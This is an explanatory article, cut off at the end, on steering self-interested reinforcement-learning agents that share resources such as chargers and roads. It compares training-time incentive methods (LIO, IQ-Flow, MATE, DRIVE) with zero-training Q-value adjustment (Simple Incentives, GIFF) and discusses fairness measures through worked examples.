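# Steering self-interested learning agents on shared resources without retraining them

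## What does it mean to steer agents by changing the values they hold?

Software agents increasingly share scarce resources such as roads, charging points and computing budgets. If each agent has learned to pursue only its own reward, the group often ends up with less than it could have had, or with a very uneven division. A coordinator who dislikes the result can either retrain the agents or adjust the numbers they use to rank their options at the moment of decision. The second approach, zero-training steering, changes the outcome without any further learning. Understanding how it works and where it might fail requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and a little game theory.

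### Reward, policy, Q-value, greedy choice

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its situation. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, so a reward now counts for more than the same reward later.

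A Q-value, or action value, is the agent's estimate of the total future reward it will get if it takes a given action now and then follows its usual policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses a corridor of three cells as a minimal example. The agent stands in the middle cell. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell pays 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. The Q-value of stepping right therefore satisfies

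$$Q = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times Q,$$

which gives 0.8/0.82, or about 0.98. Stepping left first and then heading right as usual comes to about 0.79. A greedy choice is simply the action with the highest Q-value, so the agent steps right.

The agent doesn't need to plan when it chooses, because the Q-value already includes the later consequences. A greedy agent picks the action with the larger Q-value, so adding 0.2 to the value of "left" makes it go left, even though the corridor hasn't changed and the agent has learned nothing. The difference in Q-value between the action an agent prefers and the one the coordinator wants is called the action gap. Here the gap is roughly 0.18, so adding 0.2 is enough to overcome it.

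### Several learners in one environment

A self-interested agent maximises its own reward and gives no weight to the rewards of others. When several such agents share an environment, each agent's Q-values depend on how the others behave. Kumar and Yeoh (2025) explain in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* that an agent estimates its values from its own observations, without knowing what the others are about to do, and the estimate averages over the policies everyone follows. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent may treat the others as part of the environment while their policies are fixed, but this simplification fails once they are all learning at the same time.

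Game theorists call a greedy choice a best response when the other agents' policies are held fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which every agent is playing a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two greedy agents both defect and get a total of 2 instead of the 6 they would get by cooperating.

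A social dilemma is a situation in which individually rational behaviour leads to a collectively worse result. Learning does not get agents out of it. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that independent learners converge to defection in the prisoner's dilemma. They add that normalising the rewards, a common way to stabilise training, does not change this because it preserves the order of the payoffs.

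The price of anarchy measures how much worse the total outcome is when agents act selfishly. It is the best achievable total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, or the inverse when the total is something to minimize, such as travel time. For the prisoner's dilemma above it is 6/2 = 3. A more realistic case is Pigou's road network, which Garrido-Merchán also works through. Traffic can take a wide road that always takes 1 unit of time, or a narrow one that takes *x* units, where *x* is the share of traffic using it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so selfish drivers all take it and each spends 1 unit. A planner would split the traffic evenly, for an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, so the price of anarchy is 1/0.75 = 4/3.

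More training can't close that gap, because drivers who learn well will learn to take the narrow road. A toll equal to *x*, the delay that one more driver imposes on the rest, does close it. The narrow road's travel time plus toll is then 2*x*, compared with 1 for the other road, so half the drivers switch and the average travel time, excluding the toll, falls to 0.75.

Agents built on language models now run into shared-resource problems too, but selfishness only partly explains them. *Worse Together* (2026) tested, in four environments, whether several users were better served by a separate agent each or by one coordinator for all of them. Separate agents often did worse, although the size and even the direction of the gap varied with the model and the environment. The causes included declining participation, unfinished work and requests that never reached the relevant agent, so the gap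 is not strictly a price of anarchy. The findings bear on familiar situations, such as researchers sharing a compute budget.

### Two vehicles and one charger

Suppose two electric vehicles, A and B, need the same charger. A has received 10 units of reward so far and B has received 2. Charging now has a Q-value of 4 for A and 3 for B. Passing, or leaving the charger to the other vehicle, has a Q-value of 0 for both. If each vehicle independently chooses the action with its highest Q-value, both drive to the charger, and whichever happens to arrive first gets it. If that is B, their combined value is 3 instead of the 4 they would get if A charged.

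An arbitrator is a central decision-maker that collects the agents' values and allocates the resource. In Kumar and Yeoh's version, every agent sends in its Q-value for each available action. The arbitrator then assigns each agent exactly one action so that total use stays within the supply and the sum of Q-values is as high as possible. With one charger, either A charges (4 + 0), B charges (0 + 3), or neither does (0), so the arbitrator lets A charge.

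Now let the arbitrator add a bonus *b* to B's value for charging before it compares the sums. B gets the charger when 3 + *b* > 4, that is, when the bonus is more than 1. That is zero-training steering in its smallest form. (Kumar and Yeoh's method, GIFF, computes such adjustments from the Q-values and the record of past payoffs.)

The bonus *b* exists only in the arbitrator's sum. It isn't a payment, so B still receives a charge worth 3, and it doesn't change what either vehicle prefers. A still ranks charging above passing by 4, but it passes because the arbitrator has the authority to decide. The small bonus is enough only because of that authority. A coordinator without it would have to make passing A's own greedy choice, which would mean overcoming A's full action gap of 4.

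### A larger total or a fairer division

Whether the bonus improves the outcome depends on what "better" means. The payoff vector **Z** lists what each agent has received so far, and here it starts at (10, 2). If the Q-values are accurate, the two ways of using the charger compare as follows.

| | Payoff vector (A, B) | Total | Worse-off vehicle | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (10, 2) | 12 | 2 | 16 |
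| A charges | (14, 2) | 16 | 2 | 36 |
| B charges | (10, 5) | 15 | 5 | 6.25 |

A coordinator who cares about total welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs, should let A charge. One who cares about fairness should choose B, whether fairness means raising the worse-off vehicle's payoff or reducing the gap between the two payoffs. The bonus lowers the pair's total payoff by 1 unit in order to divide it more evenly. It doesn't recover any loss from selfish play, because the arbitrator's original choice already had the highest total.

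Kumar and Yeoh combine both aims in one objective, (1 − β)*U* + β*F*, where *U* is the total, *F* is a fairness measure that grows as the division gets fairer, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. In the charger example, B gets the charger once β passes 1/4 if *F* is the payoff of the worse-off vehicle, but once β passes about 0.03 if *F* is minus the variance. A coordinator who announces only "a fairness weight of 0.1" therefore leaves it unclear who will charge, since B gets the charger under the second measure but not the first.

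The case for B also depends on the vehicles' history. If both had started from zero, the worse-off one would finish with 0 no matter which one charged, and most of the reason to choose B would disappear.

The aims do not always conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives both the highest total and an equal split, and Pigou's toll concerns only total travel time. Where the aims do conflict, the output lost to fairness can depend heavily on timing. Kumar and Yeoh describe four agents competing for a single job over 100 steps. The holder earns 1 per step, but each change of holder uses up a step in which nobody earns. If one agent keeps the job throughout, the total is 100 and the other three get nothing. Constant turn-taking splits the earnings evenly but halves the total to 50. The best equal division gives each agent 24, for a total of 96, which is only 4 per cent below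 the maximum.

### Three moments at which a coordinator can act

A value-based learner turns rewards into Q-values, Q-values into a policy, and the policy into a decision. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey of how people can guide a learning agent, sorts the methods by which of these stages they affect. It covers a human teacher guiding a single learner, but a coordinator can intervene at the same stages with many learners. Which stages are useful depends on when the coordinator starts intervening.

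**While the agents first learn**, the coordinator can alter the reward as a training-time incentive. If B receives an extra reward of 2 whenever it charges, then, other things equal, its Q-value for charging will settle near 5, which beats A's 4 without any help from the arbitrator. Altmann and colleagues' method also works during training: the agents pass differences in reward to one another, which makes cooperation the more rewarding choice. This approach requires access to the reward signal and the training run. The result is also hard to reverse, because B will keep bidding 5 after it has caught up with A, unless the extra reward depended on the payoff record from the start.

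**While the agents are in use and still learning**, the coordinator has more options. It can alter the reward with a toll, or the value used in the decision with a bonus at the point of allocation. It can also alter the information the agents receive. Garrido-Merchán calculates what this can achieve in the game of chicken, where two drivers each swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 6 each. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go straight, they get nothing. When the drivers randomise independently, their joint payoff averages 9.33 at equilibrium. A mediator can raise this average to 10.5 by drawing an outcome at random, with both swerving half of the time and each driver going straight alone a quarter of the time, and telling each driver only its own part. Neither gains by disobeying. Messages alone cannot achieve the joint payoff of 12 that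 the drivers would get by both swerving every time, so the coordinator would have to change the payoffs to reach it.

To use tolls or messages, a coordinator must be able to change the agents' rewards or observations, but it does not need to read their Q-values. These methods work only if the agents respond, and their responses will change as they learn.

While the agents are in use with fixed values, changing the reward has no effect because they aren't learning from it. The coordinator has to influence their decisions directly. The survey describes action biasing, which does this for a single agent. When the agent chooses an action, the technique adds a term to each Q-value and takes the action with the highest sum, leaving the stored Q-values unchanged. Zero-training steering does the same for a group, with an arbitrator choosing the actions.

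The arbitrator needs an unusual kind of access, which includes every agent's Q-value for every available action, control over the allocation and, if the aim is fairness, the payoff record. It does not need the reward function, a model of the environment or the internals of the agents' neural networks. The agents must have Q-values to send. Kumar and Yeoh leave out learners that have only a policy, which gives the probability of each action without estimating its value.

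The word "online" can describe either of the last two cases, because it means that an intervention happens during use, whether or not the agents are still learning. Kumar and Yeoh call their framework "entirely online with zero additional training", and "zero additional training" is the important part. Altmann and colleagues use "online learning" for systems whose agents keep adapting during use. The difference affects even a simple bonus of 1.5 for B. If the values are fixed, the bonus will have the same effect every time the same numbers come up. If the vehicles are still learning, their estimates will adjust to the new pattern of who gets the charger, and a week later 1.5 may be too little, or far more than B needs.

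## How do incentives applied during training work, and what do they cost?

The main weakness of a training-time incentive is delay. An agent receives the reward after the actions that earned it, and its policy shifts slightly at the next update. The coordinator may then wait hundreds of episodes, or complete runs of the task, to find out whether the shift helped. Researchers have been looking for ways around this delay since at least 2018. Except in one tax simulation, they have measured success by total reward or by the cooperation that increases it.

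### A planner that looks one update ahead

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) adds a planning agent to two-player games. The planner sees what both players did and gives each an extra reward or penalty, aiming to raise the sum of their original rewards. The players are policy-gradient learners, so each repeatedly moves its policy's parameters θ a small step in the direction that raises its own expected reward, including whatever the planner adds.

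The planner's payments don't count towards the sum it is trying to raise, and they affect that sum only by changing how the players learn. Ordinary trial and error therefore tells the planner very little. Baumann and colleagues instead have it calculate how the players are about to change. If player *i* is about to move its parameters by Δθᵢ, the total *V* will change by roughly

$$\Delta V \approx \sum_i \Delta\theta_i \cdot \nabla_i V,$$

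where ∇ᵢ*V* is the direction in which player *i*'s parameters would have to move to raise the total fastest. The planner adjusts its payments to bring each Δθᵢ closer to that direction.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 whatever the other does, but raises the pair's total by 2. Without the planner, every update moves the players away from cooperation. An extra reward of more than 1 for cooperating reverses that, and the planner can work this out before any behaviour changes.

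Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on three games, with ten runs of 4,000 episodes each. Every player began with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating. The researchers then switched the planner off and let the players learn for another 4,000 episodes.

| Probability of mutual cooperation | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
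| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switch-off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation survived fully only in the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each player but cooperating alone is the worst. Once both players cooperate there, neither gains by stopping. In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the players eventually learned to do so. In chicken, the average total fell only to 5.73, because the pair still gets 5.5 out of a possible 6 when only one player defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, it fell from 5.98 to 2.60.

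These collapses happened because the players went on learning. If Baumann and colleagues had frozen the policies when they removed the planner, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would have stayed at 98.7 per cent. A population that keeps learning needs a permanent planner unless cooperation is already an equilibrium. That planner may need to apply only small incentives, though. As defection became rare, the planner in their experiment stopped rewarding cooperation and only punished the occasional defection, so the total incentives it applied shrank towards zero.

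The information the planner needs is harder to provide. The calculation uses the players' policy parameters and gradients, and the results above also rely on exact values for their policies. When the planner had to estimate those values from sampled play, mutual cooperation reached only 61.3 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2 per cent in chicken. The average payment per round in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31. Baumann and colleagues suggest that a planner without access to the parameters could infer them from the players' actions, but leave that for future work.

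### Agents that learn to pay each other

LIO, the method Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, uses no central planner. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate neural network called an incentive function. The network takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and outputs a reward for each other agent.

In each training cycle, the agents play an episode, receive rewards from each other and update their policies, then play a second episode with the updated policies. Each agent that gives rewards works out how the rewards it gave in the first episode changed the recipients' policies, and how those changes affected its own environmental reward in the second. It then adjusts its incentive function to increase that environmental reward. A penalty term discourages it from giving more reward than it needs to.

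*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) had already introduced a simpler approach, in which giving a reward is one of the agent's ordinary actions. Yang and colleagues compared LIO with agents that give rewards this way in a game called Escape Room. An agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it gets a penalty of 1. With two agents, the best possible total is 9. LIO agents came close to this, while agents with a giving action sometimes succeeded but varied widely across the 20 runs. Standard reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward that follows in the same episode, but a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes.

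Yang and colleagues also used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one agent defects. If an agent receives η_C for cooperating and η_D for defecting, its probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

$$\eta_C - \eta_D - 1.$$

Two LIO agents with exact gradients provably keep raising η_C and lowering η_D, which makes this expression positive and leads both to cooperate. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from play, they came close to the best joint reward of −2 in training runs of 60,000 five-round episodes.

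But when only one of the two agents used LIO, it gave its partner incentives to cooperate and kept defecting itself. Their joint reward was near −3, better than the −4 from mutual defection, but before counting the incentives, the rewards were split as unequally as the game allows. An LIO agent maximises its own reward, so any benefit to the group is a by-product.

In Cleanup, a more complex game, apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river. One LIO agent learned to clean while the other picked the apples and rewarded it for cleaning, and their total reward approached that of agents under a single controller. After 40,000 episodes, however, the apple-picker also began to reward cleaning shots that missed the waste. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had "forgotten" the difference because its partner no longer missed. A new partner that did miss would therefore be rewarded for useless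 work.

LIO needs either the other agents' parameters and gradients or a model of those agents based on their observations, actions and rewards. To build that model, an agent must know that the others use reinforcement learning. The designer must also set a maximum incentive for each game and a weight for the cost term. If the weight is too high, the incentives fall to zero before any agent has learned from them.

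### Central designers and logged experience

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) again uses a central designer to set the incentives. The designer lets the agents update, measures social welfare in the next episode and traces the result back through those updates. A gradient that passes through another learner's update is called a meta-gradient. The approach extends the planner's look-ahead to larger environments, where Baumann and colleagues' version became numerically unstable.

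In an Escape Room with five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the designer's score reached the optimum of about 26. That is 30 for the three agents who leave, minus 2 in penalties for pulling the lever and about 2 for the incentives that persuade the other two to pull it. A designer trained by standard reinforcement learning succeeded in one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search that chose its settings.

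The designer also set taxes in a simulated economy, where its objective was productivity multiplied by an index of equality. Over four runs of 200,000 episodes, it scored higher than both the US federal tax schedule and the standard learning designer. It produced more output but less equality than the federal schedule.

Another run, whose agents had first trained without taxes, shows why the delay matters. By episode 1,300, the designer was taxing skilled agents so heavily that incomes after redistribution were almost equal. Its score peaked at that point, so a coordinator judging the policy then would have called it a success. But the agents later learned that high earnings were no longer worth the effort, and productivity fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. Productivity recovered after the designer changed the taxes.

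*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) removed the need for access to the learners' internals. Its mechanism uses recorded states, actions and rewards to estimate three Q-values for each agent's actions: one for the agent's own environmental reward, one for that reward plus the incentives, and one for the group's total reward. It relies on offline reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of policies that the recorded agents may never have followed.

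IQ-Flow then compares the action that is best for the agent, incentives included, with the one that is best for the group. If they differ, it adjusts the incentive until the group's best action also has the highest value for the agent. This resembles zero-training steering, which also uses Q-values to close an action gap, but IQ-Flow turns the result into a reward that the agents must learn from before their behaviour changes.

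The mechanism removed the temptation to defect from the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt within 750 episodes. In the five-agent Escape Room it reached the best total of 28, the same outcome as the 26 above but without the payments deducted. In two-player Cleanup it matched agents trained on a shared reward, but its results became erratic late in training as the agents' policies drifted away from the mechanism. Guresti and colleagues therefore reset the agents every 1,000 episodes and made them learn from scratch, which would rarely be practical outside a simulation.

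Reusing a finished mechanism was more successful. New agents learned much faster with a trained, frozen mechanism than under a shared reward. A coordinator can therefore design the incentive once, but every new population still has to train with it.

Newer methods also don't need to know how the agents learn. The planner in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) observes the agents' behaviour and changes its incentives more slowly than they adapt. The planner in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) learns the agents' costs while steering them. The one in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) revises its payments each "season" after observing noisy records of what the agents did. All three methods depend on the agents continuing to respond to payments.

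### Fixed payments between agents

Agents can also reward each other according to a fixed rule, so they don't have to learn an incentive function. The simplest version is gifting a set amount, which works best when the obstacle to cooperation is risk. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), agents chose between foraging alone and hunting together. Gifts early in training made hunting less risky, and the agents learned to hunt. Gifts are less effective when the obstacle is the temptation to exploit a partner. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) reports mutual defection among quantum versions of Q-learning agents when each gift took as much reward from the giver as it gave the recipient. With one version of a protocol called MATE, the agents reached more than 87 per cent mutual cooperation.

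In MATE, which Phan and colleagues (2024) tested under communication failures and rule-breaking, agents exchange tokens that each add or subtract a fixed reward *x*. Label the prisoner's dilemma payoffs *T* for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating against a defector. With MATE, mutual cooperation pays each agent *R* + 2*x*, a lone defector gets *T* − *x* and its partner gets *S* + *x*. Mutual defection still pays *P*. Cooperation is at least as good as defection against either choice by the other agent if

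$$x \ge \max\left(P - S,\ \frac{T - R}{3}\right).$$

With *T* = 0, *R* = −1, *P* = −2 and *S* = −3, the token must be worth at least 1. That is the usual default, and Altmann and colleagues point out that other methods use the same value without examining it.

Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the payoffs to 0, −10, −20 and −30 but leaves the agents in the same dilemma. With a token of 1, however, an agent facing a cooperator gets −8 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. An agent facing a defector gets −29 for cooperating and −20 for defecting. Defection is better in both cases, and only a token of 10 or more would change that.

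Choosing a very large token to be safe may not work either. *MEDIATE* (2024), which looked for ways to set the value automatically, found that a token of 1 failed in a coin-collecting game with scaled-down rewards, even though it was more than large enough according to the formula. The agents also need to use the same value. Pairs that both used 1 or both used 2 cooperated more than pairs that used one of each.

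### DRIVE: exchanging reward differences

Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, replaces the fixed token with a difference between the agents' own rewards. After every step, the agents do the following:

1. Each agent checks whether the step went at least as well as it expected. It adds its reward to the discounted value of its new situation and subtracts the value of the old one. If the result isn't negative, it sends its reward to its neighbours.
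2. A neighbour that receives this reward subtracts it from its own average reward in the current training epoch (a batch of episodes between updates) and sends back the difference, Δ.
3. The sender adds Δ to the reward it will learn from, and the neighbour subtracts Δ from its own. With several neighbours, only the lowest difference counts.

Suppose agent 1 repeatedly defects against agent 2 in the original game. Agent 1 receives 0, which is better than it expected, so it sends 0. Agent 2 has been averaging −3 and replies with −3 − 0 = −3. Agent 1 now learns from a reward of 0 + (−3) = −3 and agent 2 from −3 − (−3) = 0, so the exchange has swapped *T* and *S*. When both agents steadily cooperate or both steadily defect, the difference is zero and their rewards stay the same.

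| Reward an agent learns from | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating, original game | −1 | −3 |
| Defecting, original game | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperating, with DRIVE | −1 | 0 |
| Defecting, with DRIVE | −3 | −2 |

With DRIVE, cooperating gives a higher reward in both columns: −1 rather than −3, and 0 rather than −2. Cooperation is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other agent does. DRIVE makes cooperation dominant in any prisoner's dilemma, because *R* is always greater than *S* and *T* is always greater than *P*. Altmann and colleagues note that this result concerns the agents' incentives and does not guarantee that their learning will converge.

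The full swap also depends on repeated defection. A lone defector learns from a reward of *T* + (average − *T*), which equals its partner's average reward. If the partner has spent most of the epoch in mutual cooperation, that average is close to −1, so a single defection earns almost the same as cooperating. The penalty grows to −3 only as the exploitation continues. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one lucky or unlucky step would not trigger a large transfer.

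If every reward is 10 times larger, the exploited agent's reply becomes −30 and the swap still works. Against a cooperator, an agent gets −10 for cooperating and −30 for defecting, and against a defector it gets 0 for cooperating and −20 for defecting. More generally, if every reward *r* becomes *cr* + *b*, with *c* positive, every difference between rewards is *c* times as large and the adjusted rewards change in the same way as the originals. The training procedure then normalises each agent's returns, which cancels out *c* and *b* and leaves the policy updates unchanged.

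Altmann and colleagues tested this in four environments:

- a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above;
- two coin-collecting games, with two and four agents, where taking another agent's coin earns 1 and costs its owner 2;
- a harvesting game in which 12 agents share apples that stop growing back if they pick them all.

Each method ran 20 times for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes, or 40,000 episodes per run. With constant rewards, DRIVE had little advantage over MATE. Both led in the two-agent coin game, DRIVE was slightly ahead with four agents, and MATE was slightly ahead in the harvesting game.

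The methods began to differ in performance when the rewards changed during training. One schedule raised the rewards steadily to five times their original size, another shrank them to about 2 per cent of it, and a third started at ten times and increased in steps. None of these noticeably affected DRIVE. Under a fourth schedule, which made the rewards oscillate, cooperation with DRIVE dipped whenever they came close to zero but soon recovered. MATE, with its token fixed at 1, maintained its performance only under the steady increase in the harvesting game. Elsewhere its performance fell markedly, sometimes below that of agents with no incentives. LIO maintained its performance in the four-agent coin game but not in the others.

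DRIVE handles these schedules by design, because they affect every agent equally. The proofs do not cover rewards that hit a ceiling, or a change that affects only one agent. Suppose a faulty sensor multiplied only agent 2's rewards by 10. When both cooperated, agent 1 would receive −1 and agent 2 would receive −10, and DRIVE would penalise agent 1 as though it had exploited its partner.

DRIVE also relies on the agents to follow the protocol. With two agents, a defector who never sends its reward keeps all of it (0) and leaves its partner with −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that withholding brings no stable advantage, because the agent gives up the benefits of the exchange. This is unconvincing for two agents, since the exchange adds nothing to mutual cooperation and the silent defector gets 0 instead of the −1 it would get by cooperating. In larger groups, one honest neighbour is enough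 to penalise a defector who sends its reward, but they accept that nobody can penalise a silent defector. A false reply can also cancel a deserved penalty or impose an undeserved one.

### What has to be redone

The methods differ most in the access they require and in how they cope with a change in the size of the rewards.

| Method | What it needs from the agents | Length of training in one experiment | If all rewards become 10 times larger |
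|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues' planner | Policy parameters and gradients | 4,000 episodes (matrix games) | Raise the limit on payments and retrain |
| LIO | Parameters and gradients, or enough data to model them | 60,000 episodes (prisoner's dilemma) | Raise the limit on payments and retrain |
| Meta-gradient designer | Policy parameters and gradients | 200,000 episodes (tax simulation) | Raise the limit on payments in Escape Room and retrain |
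| IQ-Flow | A joint record of states, actions and rewards | 750 episodes (matrix games) | Raise the limit on payments, re-estimate the Q-values and retrain |
| MATE | Tokens of an agreed value | 40,000 episodes (DRIVE comparison) | Choose a new token and retrain |
| DRIVE | Honest reports of rewards and differences | 40,000 episodes | Nothing |

These methods don't strictly require a simulator, but they usually need one because they take so much training. Few operators would let real vehicles compete badly for chargers for tens of thousands of episodes while an incentive took effect.

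Changing the goal takes more work than changing the scale, even for DRIVE. Suppose the coordinator of a charging network has been maximising the total and now wants to protect the worst-off vehicle. A central planner or designer would need a new objective and a new training run. IQ-Flow might be able to re-estimate the group's Q-values from its existing records, but the agents would still have to learn from the new incentives. LIO and DRIVE have no setting for the group's goal, so the coordinator would have to redesign the method. DECAF trains fairness directly into the agents' values, which also ties the result to the goal used during training. By contrast, an arbitrator that adjusts existing Q-values can change the weight on fairness from one decision to the next.

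Applying incentives during training also has two advantages. Agents who have learned to cooperate do so by their own choice, which matters where nobody has the authority to allocate the resource. They can also discover behaviour that selfish learners rarely try. In Escape Room, agents without incentives either stayed where they were or went to the door, so they had little chance to learn what pulling the lever could do. A coordinator who steers such agents without retraining them has to rely on Q-values that reflect this limited experience.

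## How can an incentive be computed from values the agents already have?

When A and B competed for a charger, a bonus of just over 1 was enough to send it to B, but someone had to choose that number. A coordinator with a thousand vehicles needs a rule that computes each bonus from what it already has, the agents' Q-values and past payoffs. Simple Incentives was an early rule of this kind, written for ridesharing, and GIFF extends the idea to other resources and other notions of fairness. Both give up some of the total payoff to divide it more fairly.

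### The allocation problem

Each agent *i* sends the arbitrator its Q-value for every action *a* open to it, written $Q_i(a)$. The arbitrator sets a variable $x_i(a)$ to 1 if it assigns that action to that agent and to 0 if it doesn't. Kumar and Yeoh state its problem as

$$\max \sum_i \sum_a x_i(a)\, Q_i(a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x_i(a) = 1 \ \text{ for every agent } i, \qquad \sum_i \sum_a x_i(a)\, c_k(a) \le R_k \ \text{ for every resource } k.$$

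Here $c_k(a)$ is the amount of resource *k* that action $a$ uses and $R_k$ is the supply. The first constraint gives each agent exactly one action. Each agent can usually choose to take nothing, which guarantees that a solution exists. In the charger example, charging uses 1 unit, passing uses 0 and the supply is 1.

This is an integer linear program: the objective and constraints are simple sums, but the variables must be whole numbers, which can make it slow to solve. If each agent takes at most one item and each item goes to at most one agent, the problem becomes a matching, which the Hungarian algorithm solves quickly even for large groups. Ridesharing needs the general form because a vehicle can carry several passengers at once, so each action is a set of requests.

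Because the objective is a sum, the arbitrator can replace any $Q_i(a)$ with an adjusted number and run the same solver. Each adjustment must apply to one agent and one action, but fairness depends on all the agents' payoffs at once, so a coordinator has to split it into separate adjustments.

### Simple Incentives

Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, began with a dispatcher that already scored every possible trip. The score $s_i(a)$ is the immediate reward $R_i(a)$ plus an estimate of what the vehicle will earn afterwards, so it does the job of a Q-value. They wanted drivers to earn equal incomes and passengers to have the same chance of a ride wherever they were going. One round of matching can rarely achieve that, so each round takes a small step that reduces the variance of the payoffs,

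$$\text{Var}(\mathbf{Z}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (z_j - \bar z)^2,$$

where $z_j$ is what agent or group *j* has received so far, $\bar z$ is the average and *n* is the number of agents or groups.

If the average barely moves, raising $z_j$ slightly changes the variance at a rate of $-\frac{2}{n}(\bar z - z_j)$. Extra income for a driver below the average therefore reduces the variance, and the further behind the driver is, the larger the reduction. A trip changes only its own driver's income, by $R_i(a)$, so the adjusted score for drivers is

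$$s_i'(a) = s_i(a) + \lambda\,(\bar z - z_i)\,R_i(a).$$

The coordinator chooses the weight λ, which absorbs the constant 2/*n*.

For passengers, requests are grouped by origin and destination neighbourhood, and a group's payoff is the share of its past requests that the fleet has served. Each request in a trip adds $\lambda(\bar z - z_g)$, where $z_g$ is the share for the request's group *g* and $\bar z$ is the average share. If the fleet has served 60 per cent of a group's requests and the average is 75 per cent, each request from that group adds 0.15λ. The formula treats one more ride as raising every group's share by the same amount, although it raises a small group's share by more.

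In the charger example, the payoffs are 10 and 2, so A is 4 above the average and B is 4 below it. With rewards of 4 and 3, the incentives are −16λ for A and +12λ for B. B charges once 3 + 12λ exceeds 4 − 16λ, which happens when λ passes 1/28 (about 0.036). Kumar and colleagues first divide every driver's income by the largest income to avoid problems of scale. Here, that turns the payoffs into 1 and 0.2 and raises the threshold to about 0.36.

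Penalties for drivers who have done well may be controversial, so another version, SI(+), sets negative incentives to zero. B then needs λ to exceed 0.83, because no penalty lowers A's score.

The incentive for drivers works only through an arbitrator. A driver's factor $(\bar z - z_i)$ is the same for every trip, so it affects how the driver's bid compares with other drivers' bids but not which request the driver prefers. When Kumar and colleagues let each vehicle choose greedily for itself, the incentive had no effect on driver fairness.

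GIFF removes four limitations of Simple Incentives, which has a separate formula for each use, is tied to variance, requires the immediate reward to be known, and does not account for later effects on fairness.

### Four ways to measure fairness

GIFF works with many choices of the fairness measure *F*, and Kumar and Yeoh's proofs cover four.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Negative variance | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2$ |
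| α-fairness | $\sum_i \frac{z_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$, or $\sum_i \log z_i$ when α = 1 |
| Generalised Gini function | $\sum_k w_k z_{(k)}$, with payoffs sorted from lowest to highest and weights that never increase |
| Maximin | $\min_i z_i$, the payoff of the worst-off agent |

In α-fairness, α controls how much more a unit of payoff counts when it goes to a poorer agent. Chen and Hooker (2020) explain in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* that a small gain for an agent with payoff $u_i$ offsets a loss $(u_j/u_i)^\alpha$ times as large for a richer agent with payoff $u_j$. If A has a payoff of 10 and B has 2, a small gain for B offsets a loss for A that is five times as large when α is 1, and 25 times as large when α is 2. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary total, and very large values approach maximin.

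The generalised Gini function, which economists first used to measure income inequality, gives its largest weight to the lowest payoff. Equal weights reduce it to the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest payoff gives maximin.

*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires a fair solution to be efficient, be impartial and satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle. A solution is efficient if nobody could get more without somebody else getting less, and impartial if it treats identical agents alike. Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving payoff from a better-off agent to a worse-off one makes a division fairer, as long as the transfer doesn't simply reverse their positions. The generalised Gini function meets all three conditions if its weights are positive and strictly decreasing. Negative variance fails the efficiency condition because it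 rates two agents with nothing as highly as two agents with 100 each.

### The fairness gain

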